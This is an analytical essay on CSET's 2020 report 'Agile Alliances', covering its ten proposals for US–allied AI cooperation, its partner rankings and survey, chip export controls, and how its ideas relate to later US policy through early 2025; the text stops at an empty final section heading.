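# CSET's "Agile Alliances" (2020): a plan for democratic allies to cooperate on AI, and what became of it

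## The 2020 report: its argument and its ten proposals

*Agile Alliances* (2020) is a policy report by Andrew Imbrie, Ryan Fedasiuk, Catherine Aiken, Tarun Chhabra and Husanjot Chahal of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington. It proposes ten artificial intelligence projects for the United States to pursue with its allies, from joint controls on chip-making machines to shared weather data. The report was written for American policymakers, and some of its authors later took government posts. Its stated goal is a "democratic way of AI", meaning AI that comes with privacy protection, civil liberties and accountable government, in contrast to the surveillance and censorship systems that China and Russia use at home and export.

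CSET had opened at Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service in January 2019, a year before the report came out. In the report's press release, CSET described its job as providing nonpartisan analysis to the policy community, with a focus on AI and advanced computing for its first two years.

### Background and precursors

Most modern AI systems learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Building one takes data, algorithms (the mathematical procedures that do the learning), computing power from specialised chips, and skilled people to combine them. In its *Interim Report* (2019), the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel Congress created to advise on AI and defence, called talent the most valuable of these ingredients because people create and manage the rest.

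Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, observed that neither the United States nor China could make leading AI chips with domestic suppliers alone. This matters for export controls, which require firms to get a licence before selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad. If a government restricts only its own firms, a competitor in another country may make the sale instead. Controls on anything that several countries make therefore need allies' cooperation.

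America's alliances were in poor shape for such work. Imbrie and colleagues describe quarrels over burden sharing (how much each ally contributes to the common defence), American withdrawals from international agreements, and a fear among allies that the United States no longer put them at the centre of its strategy. Meanwhile, China and Russia were selling surveillance and censorship technology. Washington had begun to call the use and export of such technology to control a population "digital authoritarianism". Researchers discussed the subject at a workshop with officials from Congress, the State Department and the National Security Council. *Digital Authoritarianism* (2020), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, introduces the papers from that workshop. It appeared in the same month as the CSET report and concludes that the United States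 "is not ready to compete".

The best-known figure in *Agile Alliances* is its count of more than 100 countries that buy surveillance and censorship equipment from China and Russia, receive training in it, or imitate the two countries' methods. The source is Weber (2019), *The Worldwide Web of Chinese and Russian Information Controls*, which traced such practices to 110 countries. A country needed only one of these three links to count as within reach of the Chinese or Russian model. Examples include Chinese cameras in public buildings and journalists from Peru and the Bahamas attending courses in Beijing. The figure is a fair measure of how far these contacts extend, but a poor one of how many governments use the equipment for repression. Weber also found that the practices spread most readily to countries that were already authoritarian or partly so.

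*Agile Alliances* built on three documents from November and December 2019. Khan argued for coordinated American, Dutch and Japanese controls on chip-making equipment. The commission's interim report made global cooperation on AI one of five lines of effort for the government. CNAS's *The American AI Century* (2019) recommended multilateral equipment controls, joint research and work with allies on norms. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, sat on the commission, and Imbrie and colleagues thank him and Khan for comments. Robert Work, the commission's vice chairman, wrote the foreword to the CNAS report, and a CNAS expert reviewed *Agile Alliances*. Because of this overlap, the four reports' agreement about allies is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent groups would be. Imbrie and colleagues added a survey of foreign officials and a ranking of the best partners for each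 project.

### Why an alliance should beat a single country

"Agile Alliances" centrally argues that allies working together have an advantage over any one country that tries to develop AI alone. It reasons that because supply chains cross borders and researchers move, a state that aims at self-sufficiency cuts itself off from much of what it needs. The United States already has defence ties with countries that supply scientists, inventive firms, data, advanced chips and research funding. The report calculates from OECD figures that the United States and its allies account for nearly two-thirds of global spending on research and development.

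"Agile Alliances" accepts that firms and universities can cooperate across borders without government help on some things, such as data labelling. It argues that alliances are useful where markets fall short: in research on AI safety and security, in shared risk assessments and joint procurement, and in giving international action a legitimacy that no company can supply. Allies also bring diplomatic weight when countries negotiate over rules.

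The word "agile" in the title fits the report's further premise that Washington should work with different sets of partners for different purposes. A country with excellent chip factories, for example, may have little to offer on development aid. "Agile Alliances" compares America's role to that of a "systems integrator", a firm that assembles other firms' components into a working system.

This shows that the pooled resources are larger than America's alone, but not whether the gains from pooling them would outweigh the difficulty of getting a dozen governments to agree. Imbrie and colleagues estimate neither. The two-thirds figure covers research in every field, including work that allied firms do to compete with each other. Imbrie and colleagues also concede that allies will differ in how they approach China and Russia, though they see a growing consensus on the need for a democratic model.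 The opponent is not quite a lone country either, since China and Russia were themselves cooperating more closely, as they note in an endnote.

### Three trade-offs

The report is candid about what the strategy would cost, and puts the costs as three trade-offs.

Relying on allies adds capability but creates dependency. Cooperation also brings inefficiency and compromise, which "Agile Alliances" argues the United States can manage but never eliminate. The report adds that whoever controls the hub of a network can use the network as a weapon. Its example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange cross-border payments. The United States used SWIFT to fight terrorism and to reinforce sanctions on Iran, and China was exploring alternatives. The report's remedies are general: a stronger industrial base at home, a wider spread of partners, more diplomats who understand technical standards,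 and flexible arrangements. Each time a country exploits its position in a supply chain, it gives the target a reason to build a substitute. This applies to chips as well as to SWIFT, so the problem deserves fuller treatment than the report gives it.

The United States competes with its allies for researchers and markets, and several of the foreign officials in the survey named industrial competition as an obstacle to working with Washington. "Agile Alliances" says the United States must also find ways to work with its rivals China and Russia on AI safety and security, strategic stability and crisis management, so that accidents and misread signals do not turn into conflict. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first. The report's general rule is to expand the kinds of competition and cooperation that benefit both sides and to limit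 the kinds that end in a race to the bottom.

Safety against speed is the trade-off with the most concrete proposals attached. AI systems are brittle, and they can fail in ways that nobody predicted. A government that fears falling behind may field them before it has tested them properly, and its rivals may then do the same. The authors suggest four ways to slow this down:

- technical experts from the United States, China and Europe could agree on shared concepts and standards for robustness, meaning how well a system holds up under conditions its designers did not expect;
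- researchers could run low-stakes joint projects that summarise the AI safety literature of different countries;
- governments could support informal talks, either with officials and outside experts in the same room ("Track 1.5") or with outside experts only ("Track 2");
- countries could develop common methods for testing and verifying AI systems, including those that run critical infrastructure.

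Readers who know the report only from summaries have probably missed this part, because the press release and the executive summary, which CSET reproduces on its web page for the report, present China and Russia only as threats. More importantly, none of the ten initiatives names China or Russia as a partner or takes up the safety talks. "Agile Alliances" does not explain how Washington would persuade Beijing to share its safety work while organising a coalition to keep China dependent on foreign chips. The two aims may be compatible, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms control during a technology embargo, but somebody would have had to work out the terms.

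### Defend: technology transfer, investment and chips

"Agile Alliances" groups its ten initiatives under the verbs defend, network and project. None has a budget, whereas CNAS had asked two months earlier for $25 billion a year in federal AI research funding by 2025.

Initiative 1 aims to stop sensitive technical information from reaching China. Many of the transfers that worried the authors are legal or fall into a grey area, such as those through technology transfer centres, research grants and scholarships for study abroad, so intelligence agencies understand them poorly. Imbrie and colleagues want the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to work with their allied counterparts to collect and analyse data on these transfers, standardise the screening of visa applicants, and agree on what makes a transaction risky. A joint cyber defence programme would help small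 and medium-sized firms, which are easy targets for theft. The authors acknowledge that few Chinese students knowingly take part in espionage.

The boldest idea here is a set of "AI economic zones" modeled on Europe's Schengen Area, where people travel between 26 countries without border checks. Countries that accepted common rules on industrial espionage and technology transfer would gain free movement or visa waivers for their researchers, and countries that broke the rules would lose privileges. The idea is attractive because it offers scientists something in return for tighter security, but it gets only one paragraph. The rules would govern individual researchers' conduct, while the penalties would fall on whole countries, and *Agile Alliances* does not say who would decide that a country had broken the rules.

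Initiative 2 deals with investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a panel of government departments, reviews foreign purchases of American firms for risks to national security. "Agile Alliances" proposes that it build a common intelligence picture with similar bodies abroad, especially on joint ventures and minority stakes, which attract less notice than takeovers. The governments would also agree on data-based criteria for which kinds of deal count as a risk. The case for doing this jointly is strong because an investor turned away by one country can look for the same technology in another.

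Initiative 3 calls for joint export controls at the chokepoints of the chip supply chain, the steps that only a few countries can perform, to keep China dependent on imported AI chips.

### Network: data, research, talent and military systems

The proposals under the second heading cover what allies could build together. Initiative 4 would have them share non-sensitive government data, such as weather records, epidemiological data and video from self-driving cars, in common formats and with common rules for labelling and storage. The United States, Britain and France already cooperated on predictive maintenance for the C-130J transport aircraft, using data to foresee when a part will fail, and "Agile Alliances" proposes extending the scheme to other aircraft and countries. A comment that CSET published on the commission's interim report was also optimistic, and argued that the commission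 was too gloomy about data sharing because American and allied approaches to privacy were converging. The label "non-sensitive" is harder to apply to one of the examples in Initiative 4, in which NATO members would pool "militarily relevant datasets" on shipping in the Black Sea.

For personal data, Initiative 5 would instead fund machine learning methods that protect privacy. In federated learning, each hospital or phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model, so the records stay where they are. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and return an encrypted answer that only the holder of the key can read. A related technique, secure multiparty computation, lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its own input secret; "Agile Alliances" mentions its use against tax fraud. Governments would coordinate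 research on these methods, pick realistic uses and write technical guidelines. They would also fund work that makes personal data less necessary, such as training on synthetic data.

For the research challenge in Initiative 7, the US National Science Foundation could coordinate the timing and topics of its calls for AI research proposals with bodies such as the European Research Council, so that their calls complement each other. Suggested themes include how people and machines work in teams, and how to verify that a complex control system will behave as intended. The researchers would meet every year and plan the next round. The authors want public money to go especially to safety and security, where they expect private firms to do less.

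Initiative 8 proposes exchange programmes, joint scholarships, workshops and help with job placement to ease competition between countries for AI researchers. With these in place, a country that lost a scientist to an ally would still benefit from that scientist's work and contacts. These measures are mild, given that the commission had called people the most valuable ingredient of all. CNAS instead recommended changing immigration law to raise the cap on H-1B visas, the main American permit for skilled foreign workers, and remove it for holders of advanced degrees.

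The remaining project, Initiative 6, is military. Allied forces need to be interoperable, meaning that their equipment, data and procedures must work together in the field. "Agile Alliances" proposes common standards for the safety, security and interpretability of military AI (interpretability is how well people can understand why a system produced a given result). Allies would measure accuracy against the same benchmarks, using the same training and test data. They would hold wargames to test whether sharing certain datasets and algorithms helps them resist attacks on their AI systems. Mixed teams of officials and programmers would write software for joint exercises, modeled on Kessel Run, a US Air Force software project. Through a joint cloud fund, allies such as the United States, Britain and Canada could also buy computing time in bulk from large technology companies and distribute it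 as credits and through publicly funded research.

*Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020), published a month later in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives reasons to doubt how much this would help in an actual war. It argues that AI can make it harder for allies to fight together and to decide whether to fight.

The first operational problem is unequal capability. In the 1999 air war over Kosovo, many NATO members had few precision-guided weapons and little training in their use, so a handful of countries carried out most of the campaign. AI could divide an alliance into "haves" and "have-nots" in the same way. The second problem is sharing data. Allies usually exchange finished intelligence, such as a briefing that leaves out how they obtained the information. Training an AI system may require large amounts of raw images and intercepted signals, which can reveal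 exactly what a country's sensors can detect. If allies pool their data, an enemy can plant false examples through the member with the weakest defences, and the errors will spread to everyone who uses the system.

Allied decisions suffer because AI speeds up events while consultation stays slow. Lin-Greenberg cites a precedent from the 1970s, when analysts cut their estimate of the time the Warsaw Pact needed to prepare an attack from 30 days to 14, which shrank NATO's time for deliberation from a week to four days. AI could shorten such intervals much further. Allies also differ in how far they trust AI. In a 2018 survey, 13 per cent of respondents in Japan said they trusted it, against 25 per cent in the United States and 43 per cent in Turkey. An enemy could also circulate deepfakes, realistic fabricated recordings, in which an allied leader appears to abandon a commitment. President Trump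 had already questioned in public whether some NATO members were worth defending, so such a forgery would have been easy to believe.

The CSET plan meets the operational half of this objection fairly well. It proposes common standards, shared benchmarks and wargames, all of which Lin-Greenberg also recommends. Both recommend secure multiparty computation too, although Lin-Greenberg would apply it to secret intelligence and Imbrie and colleagues would use it to protect personal privacy. The cloud fund might narrow the gap between haves and have-nots, but the three countries in the example are unlikely to be the ones that fall behind. The hardest problem is sharing raw intelligence, and the plan offers little beyond exercises to address it.

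The plan says little about the politics of allied decision-making. Imbrie and colleagues warn that faster warfare may tempt leaders to put AI into early warning and command systems, and that adversaries may use AI for disinformation, but they propose no initiative in response. Lin-Greenberg suggests that allies give commanders authority in advance to respond within agreed limits, as NATO considered doing for missile defence, and that they set up agencies to detect and expose deepfakes. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that advance authority is risky, since a junior officer might use force in ways no government wanted, or act on a forged order. The article draws on alliance history and reasoning about the technology, and is presented as a framework for later testing. Even so, it identifies a real gap, because allies whose computers exchange data perfectly may still fail to agree in time on what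 to do.

### Project: standards and digital infrastructure

The last two initiatives extend beyond the alliance to the rest of the world. Initiative 9 would have the United States lead its allies in writing international rules for AI. The OECD, a group of 36 mostly wealthy democracies at the time, had already adopted principles on AI in May 2019, and the International Organization for Standardization was drafting technical standards. China was also active in this field, particularly in the bodies that set standards for mobile networks. "Agile Alliances" therefore proposes a standing platform where allies would agree on a common position before meetings on international rules and standards.

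For the longer term, "Agile Alliances" proposes only that allies "explore the conditions" for a common AI market. The market's members would test and validate AI systems in the same way and certify companies that respect privacy and democratic values. Outsiders who wanted to sell into the market would then have a commercial reason to follow its rules. The mechanism is plausible, and the European Union has long used access to its own market to spread its product standards. But the members would first have to agree among themselves.

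Initiative 10 is about poorer countries. Chinese phones, networks and payment systems cost less than Western ones, and Imbrie and colleagues recognise that price often outweighs worries about privacy and security, even among America's partners. They do not want Washington to copy China's practice of trading investment for market access. They propose a consortium of governments to coordinate credit for European mobile networks and invest in the next generation of the technology. A multilateral digital infrastructure network would also help developing countries build systems that are open, secure and compatible with one another. One model is a partnership between the American aid agency USAID and development laboratories at seven universities. Donors would add AI to the governance conditions already attached to their loans and grants, and a special fund would pay for privacy-protecting machine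 learning in the recipient countries.

The lack of a budget matters more for this initiative than for any other. A government that chooses a Chinese network because it is cheap will want to know who would pay the extra cost of an alternative. University partnerships and better data protection are useful, but they do not lower the price of a mobile network. Credit might, but "Agile Alliances" does not say how much would be provided.

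## How the report chose partners, and how strong its evidence is

Imbrie and colleagues chose partners for each of the ten initiatives by applying two tests and then scoring the countries that passed both. A country needed a defence tie with the United States through a mutual defence treaty, a strategic partnership or a cooperative defence agreement. It also needed a national AI strategy, or at least an announced plan to write one.

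"Agile Alliances" lists 38 "countries and jurisdictions" in the resulting group, including the United States, China and Hong Kong, which were added for comparison, leaving 35 candidates. It omits some countries that might have qualified, among them Hungary and South Africa, because time and resources were short.

Neither test concerned a country's form of government, so Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates became candidates for a "democratic way of AI", although none of them reached a top six. Eight months later CNAS (2020) proposed a technology alliance whose members had to show a commitment to liberal democratic values, the rule of law and human rights. All nine countries that CNAS wanted as core members alongside the United States and the European Union also appear on at least one of the CSET lists, so the lack of such a requirement seems to have made little difference to which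 countries ranked highest. Singapore, where one party has governed since independence, is the awkward case. Imbrie and colleagues name it among the six best partners for shaping global AI norms. One of their indicators for that initiative was how much a government uses digital technology, and Singapore scored highest on it.

### Scores without weights

"Agile Alliances" draws on 84 indicators. Some measure what a country could contribute (capability), and others measure how well its interests and values match America's (compatibility). The report scores countries on 5 to 15 of these indicators for each initiative, with weights that vary by initiative, and names the six countries with the highest average scores "optimal partners". It prints the raw figures for those six so that readers can judge which figures matter most.

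Readers cannot judge much, however, because "Agile Alliances" prints neither the weights nor the scores, and gives no figures for the other 29 candidates. It also doesn't explain how dollars, patent counts and yes-or-no answers were put on a common scale, which is necessary before averaging them. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) calls weights "essentially value judgements" and accepts that there is no objective way to set them, but still considers such rankings defensible if the whole process is transparent. The report's ranking does not meet that standard. South Korea, for example, is on three lists, and the report mentions it among the "other high-scoring" countries for four more initiatives. Nobody outside the project can tell how narrowly it missed those four lists, or whether slightly different weights would have put it on them.

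"Optimal" also means different things in different lists. For most initiatives, countries earn points for their strengths, but for technology transfer and investment screening, they earn points largely for their exposure to China. The six partners in the investment table are listed in order of how much Chinese technology investment they received, from $6.28 billion in Britain to $0.81 billion in Japan.

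Averaging also means that a surplus on one indicator can make up for a deficit on another, a problem the OECD calls compensability. "Agile Alliances" lists India as one of six optimal partners for privacy-protecting machine learning. Of the six, India had the most AI publications mentioning privacy or anonymity (7,439), but also the least free internet, with a score of 43 on a Freedom House scale where 0 is best and Canada had 15. Whether productive researchers make up for a less free internet is a political question, and the table doesn't show how the authors answered it.

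### The same few countries

Only 15 of the 35 candidates appear on the ten lists of six. Britain and Japan are on nine lists each, Germany on eight, France and Canada on six, Australia and the Netherlands on four, and South Korea on three. Italy, India, Ireland and Singapore are on two each, and Taiwan, Israel and New Zealand are on one each.

This is an odd result for a strategy that calls for different partners for different purposes. The G7 countries other than the United States take 40 of the 60 places. They may be good at most things, but many of the indicators are also national totals, such as patents, publications, foreign aid and embassies, which favour large economies. Estonia, which the report cites as having considered using secure multiparty computation against tax fraud, is on none of the lists, not even the one for privacy technology.

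The report's conclusion that Britain, Japan and Germany would be useful for nearly everything is probably sound, though most diplomats would have guessed it. The three countries rank high on very different sets of indicators, so only a strange weighting would change the result.

### The chip chokepoint

The list for Initiative 3, on chips, looks different. Britain and Germany drop out, and Taiwan and Israel make their only appearance.

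China was importing more than $260 billion of chips a year, about one and a half times what it spent on imported oil. Its factories produced older chips in large quantities but could not make the most advanced ones. To keep China dependent on imported chips, "Agile Alliances" proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea, whose firms own every factory producing leading AI chips at scale, would then agree on the terms for selling chips to China.

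Export controls on chipmaking equipment have to come before controls on chips. CSET warned in its *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* that if governments restrict chips first, the target country will probably invest in its own chip factories and replace the imports.

The most important chipmaking machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Manufacturers label chip generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. Khan identified the Dutch company ASML as the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines, which cost more than $100 million each and are needed for 5-nanometre chips. Chipmakers can use an earlier method, immersion lithography, for chips between 45 and 7 nanometres, and ASML's only competitor there was Nikon of Japan. Without these machines or American and Japanese equipment for other steps, Chinese factories would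 eventually reach 90 nanometres at best, while leading AI chips are typically at 16 nanometres or below. Khan thought China would probably keep relying on American and allied equipment for at least another decade, but called that analysis preliminary.

Khan also described costs that Imbrie and colleagues leave out of their proposal. Sales to China made up 30 per cent of revenue at Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, 28 per cent at Nikon and 15 per cent at ASML. Equipment firms might move to countries without controls, as happened after the United States restricted satellite exports, and China could retaliate.

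An average score is a poor way to find a chokepoint, as the published chip table can illustrate. The table has eight indicators, covering chip exports, factory capacity and lithography. One is each country's share of the world's capacity to make logic chips (which calculate rather than store data), adjusted for quality by counting transistors instead of silicon wafers. The last column gives each country's average if every indicator runs from 0 for the lowest of the six countries to 1 for the highest, yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and all eight indicators have equal weight.

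| Country | Makes lithography machines (130 nm or below) | Quality-adjusted share of logic capacity | Share of its chip exports going to China | Average of the eight indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | No | 69.1% | 47.8% | 0.73 |
| South Korea | No | 4.7% | 51.5% | 0.41 |
| Israel | No | 7.1% | 66.0% | 0.40 |
| Japan | Yes | 0.1% | 37.0% | 0.28 |
| Singapore | No | 0.2% | 17.0% | 0.18 |
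| Netherlands | Yes | 0% | 3.1% | 0.13 |

The report's own weights would give different numbers. But the Netherlands comes last here, with nearly all of its score from the lithography column, although it is the only country on the list that could deny China extreme ultraviolet machines by itself. Taiwan makes no lithography machines but comes first because its factories and exports make up for that in the score. In the real supply chain, no quantity of Taiwanese chips can replace a Dutch machine. It would be better to go through the chain step by step and check whether China could buy from someone else if a given country refused.

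Imbrie and colleagues recommend working with the Netherlands and Japan on lithography. This advice comes from Khan's study of the market and does not depend on the scores they calculated. If the Dutch declined, Khan suggested, the United States and Japan could instead restrict the other types of equipment that their own firms dominate.

Two more indicators in the chip table are doubtful. Israel is listed with 7.1 per cent of capacity, compared with South Korea's 4.7, but the advanced factory in Israel belongs to Intel, an American company that Washington can regulate directly. "Agile Alliances" also suggests that a country may be more willing to join controls if it sells a large share of its chips to the United States. By that measure the prospects for Taiwan and South Korea were bad, since Taiwan sent 2.3 per cent of its chip exports to the United States and South Korea 1.7 per cent, while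 each sent about half to China.

### How the Wassenaar Arrangement decides

Imbrie and colleagues suggest five forums for negotiating chip controls. One is the World Semiconductor Council, whose members include China's chip industry association. Of the five, the Wassenaar Arrangement is the only intergovernmental body that includes both Japan and the Netherlands. Its 42 member countries coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

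*Agile Alliances* states in an appendix that the Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus and that "no single participating country has veto power", which is a contradiction. According to the Arrangement's *About Us* page, members take all decisions by consensus, and the Arms Control Association, a Washington organisation, points out that a single country can therefore block any proposal. Russia is a member. Taiwan, Israel and Singapore, half of the report's optimal chip partners, adopt similar controls but are not members.

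*Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a 2024 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says adding a technology to the Wassenaar control list can take up to three years. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions during 2025, and that a growing number of governments then adopted the controls on their own. The Netherlands and Japan had already adopted their own controls on chipmaking equipment.

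The Wassenaar Arrangement would have been the wrong tool even if no member had a veto. As Khan noted in 2019, its list already covered lithography equipment for 45 nanometres and below, but governments often granted licences anyway. Each member decides for itself whether to approve a sale. The chip plan needed a few governments to promise to refuse licences for China, whereas the arrangement is, by its own terms, "not directed against any state or group of states".

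### The survey: fifteen officials

The survey is the authors' most direct evidence of whether allies would join. In October and November 2019 they sent a 27-question online survey to 60 officials from 27 of the candidate countries and the European Union. The officials worked in science and technology agencies, foreign ministries and embassies. Fifteen replied, from 11 countries and the EU. The authors picked people by position and found some through referrals, so the sample was not random.

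Twelve of the fifteen said their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. The other three, who represented Germany, France and the EU, still regarded the United States as a like-minded ally but described recent exchanges as less fruitful. Their doubts are hard to dismiss because Germany is on eight of the ten lists and France is on six.

On average, the officials rated the United States' commitment to responsible use of AI at 7.3 out of 10, their own governments' at 7.9 and China's at 3.8. The gap between the United States and China is large enough to be meaningful, but the officials worked for governments with American defence ties and had agreed to help an American research centre, so their answers were probably biased towards the United States.

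One official's answers are also weak evidence of a government's position. Two French officials replied, and they apparently disagreed about American reliability. Two Colombian officials disagreed about whether their country would tighten its rules on 5G equipment. Yet the partner tables show such answers as a plain yes or no for the whole country.

The survey has no answers from eight of the 15 countries on the partner lists. The authors did not survey Taiwan, and nobody replied from Canada, India, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands, New Zealand or Singapore. Of the chip initiative's six optimal partners, only Japan and South Korea responded, with one official each, so the report has almost no evidence of what allies think of that initiative.

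The survey included a question on whether governments were considering tighter rules on trade in chip-making equipment, but the result is in an endnote. Five officials thought it unlikely, about half were unsure, and only those from Italy and South Korea thought it somewhat likely. So the Japanese official did not expect new rules, and the Dutch government's view is missing. The main text nevertheless describes "a high degree of alignment on AI interests and priorities". That is fair for norms and standards, where every respondent was very or extremely interested in cooperating, and for data sharing, which attracted nearly 90 per cent. Neither would cost an ally's companies much. Equipment controls would cost them a great deal, and the few answers available give little sign of support for them.

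### Errors and caveats

"Agile Alliances" acknowledges many of these limits. It calls its data "novel, if preliminary" and its fifteen respondents "a modest number". It describes counts of Chinese students as a crude measure of espionage risk, and warns that word counts in national AI strategies prove little about a country's commitment. It also notes that LinkedIn, its source for numbers of AI experts, has few users outside the English-speaking world. This problem is visible in the technology transfer table, which lists 204 AI experts in Japan and 657 in Australia, although Japan has about twenty times as many AI and computer vision patents as Australia.

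"Agile Alliances" seems to overlook some other problems. Its table on investment screening lists Britain, Germany, France and Italy as interested in working with the United States, but an endnote on the same initiative names Australia, Colombia, the Czech Republic, Italy, Lithuania and the EU. Only Italy appears in both, and the text doesn't explain the difference. According to the data-sharing section, all six partners fall under the EU's data protection regulation, but two of them, Japan and New Zealand, have their own privacy laws, which the EU accepts as adequate.

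None of this changes who the major partners are, and the case for Dutch and Japanese cooperation on lithography does not depend on the scores or the survey. The finer rankings are much less reliable, so a policymaker with reason to prefer the seventh-ranked country to the sixth could reasonably choose it.

CSET also dropped the caveats as it condensed the work. *Collaborating with allies to shape the trajectory of artificial intelligence*, a later one-page memo by Imbrie and Fedasiuk, gives the number of indicators as 34, probably a misprint for 84, since the original tables contain nearly 90 rows. It puts the allied share of world research spending at "more than two-thirds", where the 2020 report had "nearly two-thirds". It says the survey covered "more than a dozen" allies and partners, but the replies came from exactly twelve, counting the EU. It also reports that 80 per cent of officials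 considered the United States reliable, without mentioning that this meant twelve people.

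## From proposal to policy, 2020 to January 2025

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. "Agile Alliances" had five authors, and by then one of them was working on export controls in the White House. The evidence that the report shaped the policy is mixed. A citation in an official document shows that somebody in government knew the report. An author's later government post shows how its ideas could have reached policymakers. A policy's resemblance to the report's proposals is much weaker evidence, because many people in Washington were making similar proposals in 2020.

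### Citations and the commission's final report

Official citations of "Agile Alliances" are hard to find. The clearest is from the National Security Commission on AI, which in October 2020 advised the government to explore, with allies, a plan for funding "key chokepoint technologies". A footnote cites two pages of the report alongside the commission's own July recommendations. The point is a modest one, and it is unsurprising that the commission knew the report, since CSET's director was a member of the commission.

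The same recommendations suggest that the report's influence had limits, since the commission did not follow its country rankings, the most original part of the work. "Agile Alliances" had ranked Japan far above India and left Vietnam off its lists. The commission wanted to build American technology policy in Asia around India, and to sign AI agreements with six countries, including Vietnam, a one-party state.

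The final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2021, is much closer in content to the CSET plan. Chapter 15, summarised in the commission's *A Favorable International Technology Order*, proposes an Emerging Technology Coalition whose members would align their policies in seven areas, including standards, joint research, data sharing, talent, export controls and investment screening. Of CSET's ten initiatives, only military interoperability has no counterpart on the list. The commission also wanted a joint programme to help other countries buy alternatives to Chinese digital infrastructure, and a research institute in the United States that would be shared with allies and have the National Science Foundation as its main partner. The notes to the summary cite CNAS, but not "Agile Alliances".

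In a January 2021 draft, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called on the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a "presumptive denial" of licences for advanced lithography equipment going to China, meaning that officials would refuse an application unless there was a strong reason to grant it. The final version kept the idea, as van Gerven reported in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*. The recommendation covered equipment for chips at 16 nanometres and below, including immersion machines, at a time when only extreme ultraviolet machines were being kept from Chinese buyers.

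That is essentially Khan's argument from 2019, which Imbrie and colleagues had adopted for their third initiative. The draft's discussion of export controls cites a different CSET paper, Carrick Flynn's recommendations on controls for AI. CSET's influence on the commission is therefore well documented, but not the part that "Agile Alliances" played in it.

### How CSET carried the ideas forward

CSET published two shorter papers with the Brookings Institution in April 2020, and each took up part of the "defend" agenda. In *Untangling the Web*, a study of technology transfer, Imbrie and Fedasiuk (2020) counted 2,500 Chinese doctoral students and postdocs abroad who had won a Chinese government merit award between 2014 and 2018. Only a third were in the United States. They also found that about 65 per cent of Chinese technology investment abroad since 2014 had gone to countries other than the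 United States. If the United States alone closed its laboratories and firms to China, most of these channels would stay open.

This is a better argument for working with allies than anything in "Agile Alliances" on the subject, because it measures how much the United States would miss by acting alone. It does not measure how much sensitive technology China obtained, and the authors acknowledged that most of the investments probably transferred none. They recommended collecting more public data and coordinating investment screening. They reused the survey from the earlier report, in which nine of the fifteen officials said their governments had policies against sensitive transfers.

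Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, restated Khan's earlier argument for joint controls on equipment. In July, according to Export Compliance Daily (2020), both told an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which writes the export rules, that the United States should pursue only multilateral controls. The allies would first block China's access to equipment, and could then restrict chips while still allowing sales for civilian uses. The government chose a different order in 2022.

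### Other plans for a technology alliance

Even a close match between the CSET plan and later policy would be weak evidence of CSET's influence, because other think tanks made similar proposals. CNAS's *Forging an Alliance Innovation Base* (2020), published in March, a month after "Agile Alliances", proposed ways to pool allied innovation. In October, CNAS published *Common Code*, written with researchers from a German and a Japanese institute, which proposed a technology alliance restricted to liberal democracies. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, proposed a "Democratic Technology Alliance". ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, advised the government to avoid unilateral export controls on chips and work with countries that had their own semiconductor industries.

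Britain suggested a group of ten democracies that would find alternatives to Huawei's mobile networks. The State Department was recruiting countries and companies for its Clean Network programme, which had a similar purpose. By October 2020 the commission had listed 29 existing forums and initiatives with some role in international AI policy. It proposed a "coalition of coalitions", in which Washington would use each group for what it did best, with one more coalition to coordinate the others. Small foreign ministries might have struggled to staff all the meetings.

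So many plans overlapped that nobody can trace a general idea such as "democracies should set AI standards together" to one report. A specific detail would be better evidence of influence. The 2022 controls, for example, used a threshold of 16 or 14 nanometres for advanced processors, close to the one in Khan's work and the commission's. But chipmakers had changed their basic transistor design at about that generation, so officials might have chosen the same threshold without knowing of CSET.

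### The authors in government

The strongest argument that "Agile Alliances" influenced policy is that people moved from CSET into government. Tarun Chhabra was a senior fellow at CSET from 2019 to 2021, according to the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' biography, and then joined the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy. Chhabra stayed until 2025, rising to deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for technology and national security. According to the Aspen Security Forum's biography, Chhabra "led the development of US policy on export controls" and the related diplomacy with Japan, South Korea, India, the EU and others. A witness biography published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in February 2026 lists Chhabra as head of national security policy at the AI company Anthropic.

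Speaker biographies usually present their subjects favorably, and many people shape export controls. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, called Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, an architect of the October 2022 rules. Another National Security Council official, Thomas Krueger, was responsible for advice on export controls from 2020 to 2022, according to Just Security's biography. Still, Chhabra held a senior post in the relevant office while the rules were being developed. One week before they came out, Chhabra discussed technology competition with China in a public conversation, according to the Brookings Institution's transcript, *Global China* (2022).

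Others from CSET also went into government, as Chhabra did. Jason Matheny left for the White House in 2021, and Khan later worked on technology at the National Security Council. Imbrie became an adviser at the US mission to the United Nations, and Fedasiuk an adviser on China at the State Department. CSET's analysis of the chip supply chain very likely reached the people who wrote the controls, since some of them had produced it. These moves do not show that any of them consulted "Agile Alliances".

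### October 2022: controls first, agreement later

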